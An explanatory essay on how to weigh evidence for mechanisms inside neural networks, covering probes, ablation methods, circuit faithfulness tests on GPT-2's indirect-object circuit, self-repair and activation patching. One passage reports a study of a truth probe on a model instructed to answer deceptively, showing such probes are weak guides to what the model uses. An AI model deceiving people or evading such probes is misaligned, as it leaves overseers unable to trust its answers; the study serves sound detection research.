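# How to Weigh Evidence for Claimed Mechanisms Inside Neural Networks

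## What it means to say how a network computes an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It has a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's general layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to output in the finished network. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover those steps.

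Researchers who study neural networks have better access to their subject than biologists have to theirs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers know every weight, can repeat any run exactly and can alter any number inside the network at any moment. But they lack an account of the network's arithmetic that a person can follow and use to predict what the network will do next.

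### Same outputs, different steps

Two programs can add the same three numbers in different ways. Given 2, 3 and 4, program A adds 2 and 3, stores 5, and then adds 4. Program B adds 3 and 4, stores 7, and then adds 2. Both print 9, and they agree on every other input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. But they store different numbers, and overwriting the stored number with 10 makes A print 14 and B print 12. A researcher can therefore study how a network computes an answer by looking at what it stores, or by changing what it stores and watching the output.

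The two programs match at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level (what they work out) and differ at the algorithmic level (the steps they use). Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction for explanations of a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's own.

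Trained networks are less tidy than either program. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the language model GPT-2 small until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. Then they tested which partial sums it held at each layer. Through the fourth of its twelve layers the three numbers were still separate, and by the eleventh only the total remained. In between, adding the first and second numbers first matched the network better than starting with either other pair, probably because GPT-2 works from left to right and processes the second number before it reaches the third. But the match was only partial, and they concluded that the network holds different quantities for different inputs, so its computation is a mixture of the candidate orders.

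The list of candidates can also omit the right one. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

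The steps a network takes matter even when its outputs are right, partly because the outputs may be right only on the inputs somebody has tried. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text. When an apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this error. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the error easy to predict.

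### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example to study, and it is much smaller than current models.

The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. Twelve layers then process these vectors one after another, each adding to them. The running vector at each position is called the *residual stream*. Every later part of the network takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it.

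Each layer of GPT-2 small contains twelve attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each token up to the current one and adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the stream at the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. If x is the stream that enters a layer and h₁(x) to h₁₂(x) are the outputs of its heads, the stream after the attention step is x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x), and the MLP then adds its own term. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one head's output without changing the other terms in that sum. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

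The weights stay fixed after training. The *activations* of a part of the network are the numbers it produces while processing an input, and they change from one input to the next.

Philosophers of science have a working definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon (Williamson, 2019, *Establishing causal claims in medicine*). Kästner and Crook apply this idea to neural networks. A **mechanism** in a network therefore consists of parts, their activities and their organisation, which together produce a behaviour.

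A **component** is any part of the network that a researcher can single out for study, such as a neuron, a head, a layer, or a direction in the space of activations. The parts defined by the architecture are the obvious choices, but they may be poor ones because individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain.

A **feature** is a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers take to represent something in the input, such as a curve in an image. A **circuit** is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. One well-known circuit, which detects curves in the image network InceptionV1, spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights. Kästner and Crook stress that this circuit formed during training and was not specified by an engineer.

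### The running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

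They scored the network mainly by its **logit difference**, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Since a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words, such as "a" or "his", can follow too. The logit difference leaves out those words and compares only the two names. However, it can't distinguish a rise in Mary's logit from an equal fall in John's.

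Here too, more than one procedure gives the right output. One is to list the names, strike out any that occurs twice and output what remains. Another is to find the giver and output the other name. Wang and colleagues describe the task in terms of the second procedure but propose the first as the network's algorithm, which they trace to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The two procedures always give the same output on their templates. They would differ on a text like "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to", where both names occur twice.

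### Five claims of increasing strength

"GPT-2 small picks out the repeated name" could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate them with a set of principles drawn largely from the history of neuroscience. For the running example, the principles yield five claims:

1. **Presence.** The activations at some place carry the information which name occurs twice.
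2. **Use.** The network's answer depends on that information.
3. **Role.** A particular component performs a stated operation, such as detecting that a name has occurred before.
4. **Organisation.** Components with known roles depend on one another in a stated way; for instance, the detecting component acts on the answer only by way of another that copies names.
5. **Invariance.** The account also holds under other conditions: new sentence types, a longer text, a network trained afresh.

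The ladder is a simplification. Hu and colleagues call their principles recursive and allow a study to apply some of them in any order. The order isn't strict at the top either, since someone might show that a certain kind of head matters in ten networks without knowing what it does in any of them. Two further principles apply at every step. Researchers should treat their choice of object (neuron, feature, circuit) as a hypothesis that may fail, and ask how far a result depends on how they measured it.

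### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers usually use a **probe** to show that information about a property is present in a network's activations. They run many sentences through the network, record the activations at one place, label each record with the property, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the label can be recovered from the activations.

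That doesn't yet show that the network uses the information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network that demonstrates this. It takes three numbers i, j and k, and computes three internal quantities: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It then multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal quantities are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe reads i + j with perfect accuracy even though the network multiplies it by zero, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers first, like program A above.

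In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) report an earlier experiment with networks that had not been rigged. They trained the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. A probe could still tell past from present in those networks' sentence vectors about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was almost the same for networks trained on an equal number of unrestricted pairs. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors used at the start of training. When training started with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%. The experiment shows that the networks did not need tense, but it does not show that nothing in them responded to it. The networks were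 also older designs, not transformers.

A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives three reasons why a successful probe does not imply that the network uses the property being probed. The probe may have detected something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A sufficiently flexible probe can also score well by fitting noise. The first and third problems also weaken the claim that the network represents the property at all.

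A transformer can also give a wrong answer when the right one can be decoded from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on trials where a language model had picked the wrong answer from roughly fifty candidates. In one condition, a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, went further and intervened on the model. They studied a published probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe,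 and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The features on both lists were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so large effects are expected. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The features the probe ranked highest still did several times better than random features, so its ranking is a poor but not worthless guide to which features the model uses. These results come from one model and one probe.

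The opposite error is to remove what a probe reads, see little change, and conclude that the model doesn't use the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting the single direction a probe uses does not delete the information, because a new probe trained on the altered activations can still find it. When the researchers erased the whole subspace, so that no linear probe they could fit recovered the information, they found that the models' performance did depend on it. So if removing a few features has only a weak effect, as in the Gemma experiment, the rest of the vector may still have carried information about whether the statement was true. A probe supports the claim that information is present, but a claim that the model uses it needs an intervention that demonstrably removes or changes the information.

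### From use to a full account

Removing a pattern of activations gives imperfect evidence that the network uses it, because damage can spoil an answer for many reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, therefore also require that a pattern be able to misrepresent before they call it a representation. For example, if researchers swap in the activity from a sentence in which Mary does the giving, the network should now wrongly answer "John". A predictable error like this is harder to attribute to other causes than a general loss of performance.

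Even a clean effect does not establish what a component does. If disabling a head lowers the logit difference, the head might carry the name itself, mark which name is repeated, or only supply a constant that later layers depend on. Hu and colleagues use zebra finches as a cautionary example. When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, so the immediate loss was misleading about what the region itself did. To support a claim about a component's role, researchers have to state its operation in advance and derive from it which later quantities should change and which should not.

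Describing a mechanism's organisation adds how the roles of its parts depend on each other. Williamson's extreme case is the chimney, which draws smoke purely because of how its bricks are arranged. Hu and colleagues describe a subtler case in the mouse brain, where activity in a region of each hemisphere predicts the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the animal had to move. Either side can evidently keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which a list of what each side does alone would not show.

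Whether an account is invariant may depend on how abstractly researchers phrase it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed. In such a case, "head 7 in layer 9 does this" fails to generalise, while "some head does this" still holds but predicts less.

### Where the evidence comes from

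Medical researchers have long had to argue for mechanisms that nobody can observe in full. Williamson, drawing on earlier work by Clarke and colleagues, lists six sources of evidence for such mechanisms: direct manipulation (such as experiments on cells in a dish), direct observation (such as imaging or autopsy), clinical studies (from randomised trials to series of individual cases), confirmed theory, analogy (such as experiments on animals), and simulation.

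Most of these have a rough counterpart in work on networks. Researchers manipulate a network directly when they remove a component's activity (*ablation*) or replace it with activity from another input (*activation patching*). Probes are a form of observation. Close study of a single prompt resembles a case report, while tests on many inputs, with randomly chosen components for comparison, serve some of the purposes of a controlled study. Researchers can draw analogies from small networks whose mechanism they have built in or worked out completely. Simulation means running the proposed algorithm alongside the network and checking that both respond alike to the same changes.

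Neural networks are easier to manipulate than patients, but there is less confirmed theory about them. Researchers can manipulate a network with a few lines of code and repeat the manipulation exactly, while manipulation in patients is slow and often forbidden. Immunologists can judge a proposed mechanism against established immunology, but Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theoretical foundations for dividing a network into parts among the open problems in interpreting networks. The schemes researchers have proposed since 2025 for grading claims about networks have to work without such foundations.

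## Ablation: removing a part and measuring the loss

To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers usually disable the component and measure how much worse the network does. They run the network on an input and record the output. Then they run it again on the same input, but replace the component's activation with another value and let the later layers compute from that value as usual. If M(x) is the output for input x, a is the component's activation and ã is the replacement, the effect on that input is M(x) − M(x | a = ã). Researchers average this effect over many inputs.

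In the running example, suppose that ablating one attention head lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to 2.56. "Mary" would then be about 13 times as probable as "John", down from about 35 times. The ablation doesn't affect later runs because it leaves the weights unchanged.

### What to put in the component's place

The size of the effect can depend heavily on the number that replaces the activation, because later layers use that number as input. Suppose a component outputs 12 when the first name in the sentence is the right answer and 10 when the second is, and each case occurs half the time. A later part subtracts 11 from this output and adds the result to the first name's logit, so the logit rises or falls by 1.

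In **zero ablation**, researchers replace the component's output with 0. The first name's logit falls by 11 on every sentence, a far larger change than the network ever receives in ordinary use. In **mean ablation**, they replace the output with its average over some set of inputs, which is 11 here, and the first name's logit stays the same. In **resample ablation**, they replace it with the component's output on another input, drawn at random. This value is right half the time and favours the wrong name the other half.

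Zero ablation tests whether the network depends on any part of the component's output, including the part that is the same on every input. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and tests whether the network depends on the information that varies. Resample ablation replaces that information with misleading information.

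The misleading part of the measured loss can be large. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested a language model that names the sport of a football, baseball or basketball player. When they replaced activations throughout the model with their means, it scored about 33%, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, it scored 0%.

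Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two sources of damage deletion (the network loses information about the input) and spoofing (it receives false or contradictory information). To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they propose **optimal ablation**. The replacement is the single constant a* that keeps the ablated network's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones:

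a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x | a), M(x))],

where L measures the distance between two predictions and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each constant does at least as much damage as a*, and so their average does too. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must then come from spoofing.

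On the indirect-object task, most of the damage from mean, resample and zero ablation came from the choice of replacement value. For the median component of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. The ranking of the components also changed with the method. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one they got by swapping in activity from a closely matched sentence. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

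Optimal ablation has limits. Researchers have to fit a* by gradient descent for each component and task, and some spoofing may remain if every possible value carries some information about the input. A component that outputs the same essential value on every input will score zero, because a* will equal that value. Only zero ablation would show that the network needs it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the tests of a circuit

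Ablation can show that a behaviour fails without certain components (*necessity*) or that it survives when only they are left intact (*sufficiency*). Let M be the set of all components, and let F(S) be the average logit difference when every component outside S is ablated. Ablating only a set K gives F(M∖K), and K is necessary to the extent that this falls below F(M). A circuit C is sufficient to the extent that F(C) stays near F(M).

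Wang and colleagues turned these ideas into three criteria for a circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

They explain why the last two are needed with a network that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task. C₁ alone is faithful, but it is incomplete because removing C₁ from itself leaves nothing, while removing it from the network leaves C₂, which still works. The full account is C₁ and C₂ together. Removing one component from that pair does not hurt performance as long as the other circuit is intact, so the minimality test lets researchers remove a set K first.

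### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They looked for the heads that act most directly on the logits, then for the heads that influence those, and so on. At each step they replaced a head's activity along one path with its activity on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Then they examined where each head they had found directs its attention and what it writes into the residual stream. The result was 26 of the network's 144 heads, in seven classes:

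| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
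| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the right name when the name movers are missing |

The circuit uses each head only at particular positions in the sentence, which comes to 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. They took the averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The original sentences always repeat a name, so averages over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect itself. With the other heads ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the network's performance.

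The 26 heads are sufficient only with the MLPs in place, and this test kept all of them. Removing the first MLP gives the wrong name the higher logit, and removing all the later MLPs lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

A score close to 100% can also come from errors that cancel. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from the circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above that of the whole network. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the whole network's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But removing random subsets of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because the removals hurt its performance much more than the whole network's.

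The larger circuit passed the completeness test for random subsets and whole classes of heads, but failed when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging subsets one head at a time. The worst subset gave a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the network, nearly as large as the logit difference itself. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what the circuit was missing. The minimality results were better, although some heads accounted for only about 1% of the original logit difference.

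The circuit also led to a prediction about inputs outside the original templates. If the network finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, a text that repeats both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The error rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. But the network still ranked the right name higher in 77% of the texts that repeated both names, where ruling out repeated names would have left none. Something else must contribute, and Wang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand what happens on these texts.

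### How far the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test with other reasonable methods, and the score changed a lot. They list six choices that researchers make, usually without much discussion: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or single connections, what value to insert, which token positions to insert it at, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination.

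Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores were substantially higher. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full network did. This result worries them because this test corresponds most closely to the original hypothesis. Scores were lower when they ablated at every position. Resampling instead of using means also lowered scores, but the effect was not statistically significant when they ablated connections. Scores rose with the number of sentences in each average and were higher for sentences that mention John before Mary than for the reverse.

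The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Their method gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. This second method also gave much higher scores on the real data. The percentages become very large on prompts where the full network barely separates the names, and a few reached tens of thousands. But they also varied widely among ordinary prompts, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

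Results also differ with the choice of output measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its indirect-object prompts right, while Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The two figures are compatible if the first counts a prompt as right only when the right name also scores above every other word. A circuit may therefore reproduce the logit difference between the two names but not the network's choice of "Mary" over "a" or "his".

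Some of this variation reflects different research questions rather than error. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the network produce a name at all, and mean ablation for one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the network picks between names. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every input, so it is correctly included in the circuit under zero ablation and excluded under resample ablation.

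They therefore advise researchers to report the exact procedure and the task they expect the circuit to perform. Researchers who describe a circuit by its connections should ablate connections, and those who specify token positions should ablate by position. Researchers should also report the worst cases along with the average.

Li and Janson propose using optimal ablation to choose the replacement value. Under this method, the best circuit they found of the same size as the hand-built indirect-object circuit did only 29% less damage. Under the other methods, automatically chosen circuits with fewer connections did 84 to 85% less damage than the hand-built one. They count this in favour of optimal ablation because Wang and colleagues chose the hand-built circuit's heads with care. That argument assumes the hand-built circuit is roughly right, so the same result cannot be used to confirm it.

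### Redundancy

The backup name movers are a case of a general problem with removing parts one at a time. Let y = max(a, b) with a = b = 1, and let ablation set a part to 0. Removing either part alone leaves y at 1, but removing both drops it to 0. Someone who tested each part separately would conclude that neither matters, although y depends only on those two parts. If instead y = a × b, removing either part takes y from 1 to 0, so the two losses add up to twice the original output. In both examples, the separate losses can't be read as each part's share of the output.

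The later MLPs of GPT-2 small behave rather like the first formula. Wang and colleagues found that the network still did the task well when they removed any one of these MLPs, but could not do it when they removed them all. Researchers could test pairs or larger groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 26-head circuit alone has about 67 million subsets.

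### Later layers that compensate

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup name movers, heads that had contributed little before, began to copy the right name. Researchers call this *self-repair*. It differs from the formula with max(a, b), where b has the same value whether or not a is there.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing two quantities. A component's **direct effect** is what its own output adds to a logit, with all other components held fixed. Its **total effect** is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let the later layers recompute. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the right token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because the later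 layers compensate for the other 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Compensation was strongest when they ablated a middle layer, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated.

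Part of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured came from a later attention layer, which took over by contributing more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda show that if one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though no backup is involved. By layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from this reduced subtraction.

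Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated for ablations. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may contribute to it in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, using ordinary text and several families of models. Many later heads compensated for the removal, but the compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the network did better without the head. They traced part of the compensation to a step before the logits are computed, in which the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to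 the stream's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so everything that remains counts for more, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. As a very rough indication, they estimate that this offset 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise against zero ablation, which changes the stream's length most, and suggest holding the divisor at its original value during the test.

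Later layers also counteract earlier ones in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. In such models, ablating a layer should also remove some of the correction, so the loss will understate what the layer wrote. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from GPT-2 to other models.

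Researchers disagree about how much harm compensation does. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about it when the aim is only to decide which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads matter far more than the rest and will stand out even if ablation understates their effects, though borderline heads may be misclassified. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its loss. Results on the indirect-object task give some support to both views. The three name movers stood out when Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, but knocking out all three would have suggested that they hardly mattered.

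### Lesions in brains

Neuroscientists know both problems from experiments on animals. *Methods matter*, a primer on temporary and permanent lesions, describes two brain regions, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Stimulating either one can trigger a rapid eye movement. Permanently losing one region causes only passing difficulty with such movements, while losing both causes lasting difficulty. Apart from the passing difficulty, the two regions behave like a and b in y = max(a, b).

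A loss was misleading in the other direction in the songbirds that Hu and colleagues use as a cautionary example. Silencing a brain region called Nif made their song break down suddenly. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, traced the breakdown to HVC, a song-control region downstream of Nif, whose activity the silencing had disturbed. After permanent damage to Nif, that disturbance faded within days and the song returned. They describe the same contrast in rats, which lose learned movements when experimenters briefly inactivate the motor cortex but regain them after permanent lesions.

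The silenced birds' loss therefore showed what happens to HVC when its usual input suddenly changes, not what Nif does. A similar problem in networks is called spoofing. The replacement value drives later components into states they never reach in ordinary use, and the loss caused by their failure is attributed to the ablated part.

Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports that the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth was not surprised by the findings, since the brain works on several time scales and any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening. A network with fixed weights has no slow time scale, so every ablation resembles the sudden silencing, and the later layers do not readjust over the following days. To imitate a permanent lesion, researchers would have to continue training the network with the component missing. However,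 they can check for off-target effects far more easily than in a bird, by holding the later components at their original activations and measuring how much of the loss remains.

### Drawing conclusions from a loss, or from no loss

If performance drops when researchers ablate a component, they may conclude that the output depends on that component for that kind of input, relative to the value that replaced it. The conclusion is stronger if performance also drops under mean or optimal ablation, and if the drop exceeds that from removing equally many randomly chosen components. The drop doesn't establish what the component does. Wang and colleagues called three attention heads name movers because of separate tests of what the heads write. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among these heads' top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than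 20% for an average head.

If performance holds up, the network can produce the output without that component while everything else is intact. This is useful to someone who wants to make the network smaller, but it doesn't show that the intact network doesn't use the component. Another part may have taken over, a later part may have stopped counteracting it, or gains on some prompts may have cancelled losses on others. The replacement may also have preserved what the network uses from the component, such as a constant. To argue that a component is idle, researchers therefore need to show that its direct effect is small, that nothing changes when they remove it together with its likely substitutes, and that the result holds on individual prompts and under more than one replacement value. The name movers would not meet the first requirement, since no other heads directly raise the logit difference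 as much.

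## Activation patching: swapping in activity from another input

Ablation can show that a network depends on a component, but not what information it uses from that component. To find out, researchers can use **activation patching**, which replaces the component's activation on one input with its activation on a second input, chosen to differ from the first in a single respect.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three runs. Researchers first run the network on a *clean* input and store its activations. They then run it on a *corrupted* input that has a different correct answer. Finally, they run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one component's activation with the stored clean one and let the later layers compute from that. If the network now gives the clean input's answer, the component carries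 some of the information that differs between the two inputs.

In the running example, the clean input could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted input replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The two inputs differ only in which name is repeated. Patching a component that has the same activation on both will have no effect, even if the network can't do the task without that component.

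Researchers usually put the result on a scale from 0 (no better than the corrupted run) to 1 (as good as the clean run). If LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in each run, then

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose LD is 3 on the clean input and −3 on the corrupted one, and restoring one head raises it to −1.5. Recovery is then 1.5/6, or 25%. "John" is still the more likely output, and the two names become equally likely only at 50% recovery. Recovery is negative if restoring a component's clean activation moves the output further from the clean answer.

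### Restoring and disrupting

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how far LD falls. If it falls from 3 to 2.4, the loss is 0.6/6, or 10%. The same head can easily score 25% on one test and 10% on the other, because the rest of the network is processing a different sentence in each.

The two tests can even give opposite results. Take the earlier formulas for two parts, a × b and max(a, b), with a plain average for comparison, and let both parts equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one:

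| How the output depends on the parts | Restoring a alone | Disrupting a alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly: a × b | Output stays at 0, no recovery | Output falls from 1 to 0, full loss |
| As substitutes: max(a, b) | Output rises from 0 to 1, full recovery | Output stays at 1, no loss |
| Separately: (a + b)/2 | Output rises from 0 to ½ | Output falls from 1 to ½ |

Restoring a part tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back when everything else is corrupted, while disrupting it tests whether it is necessary for the answer when everything else is intact. Restoring parts one at a time misses those that work jointly. Disrupting parts one at a time, like ablating them, misses parts that can substitute for each other, and self-repair can hide the damage.

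One remedy is to patch several parts together. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a group of neighbouring MLPs with restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. The group method picked out a more sharply defined region. This could mean the MLPs work jointly, but the group result alone doesn't show which of them are needed.

### The choice of corruption and of measure

Researchers commonly corrupt a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" in one of two ways. They replace the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", or add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors and compared the two methods on several tasks.

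They restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, recovery had a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the network looks up facts there. When they replaced the subjects instead, the peak was barely visible. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

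They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never reaches on real text. Their evidence comes from the indirect-object task, where one of the early heads that detect repeated names appeared to harm performance when they corrupted the prompt with noise. On clean text this head attends from the second occurrence of a name to the first, but the noise largely removed that pattern. Replacing a token does not cause this problem, because the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence. The name movers, for instance, attended to the other name.

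Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens, but they do not claim that results from noise are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak. The methods may also disagree partly because they remove different information. Replacing the original subject with "The Colosseum" preserves the information that the subject is a landmark in a European capital, while noise destroys it. A component that supplies only the general kind of subject could therefore show recovery after noise but not after replacement.

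The choice of output measure also affects which components researchers find. Raising a token's logit by 1, with the others fixed, takes its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 1% to 2.7%. A component that works against the right answer can hardly lower a probability that is already near zero, so researchers who measure probability may overlook it. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With token replacement, they detected one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability and both when they measured logit difference.

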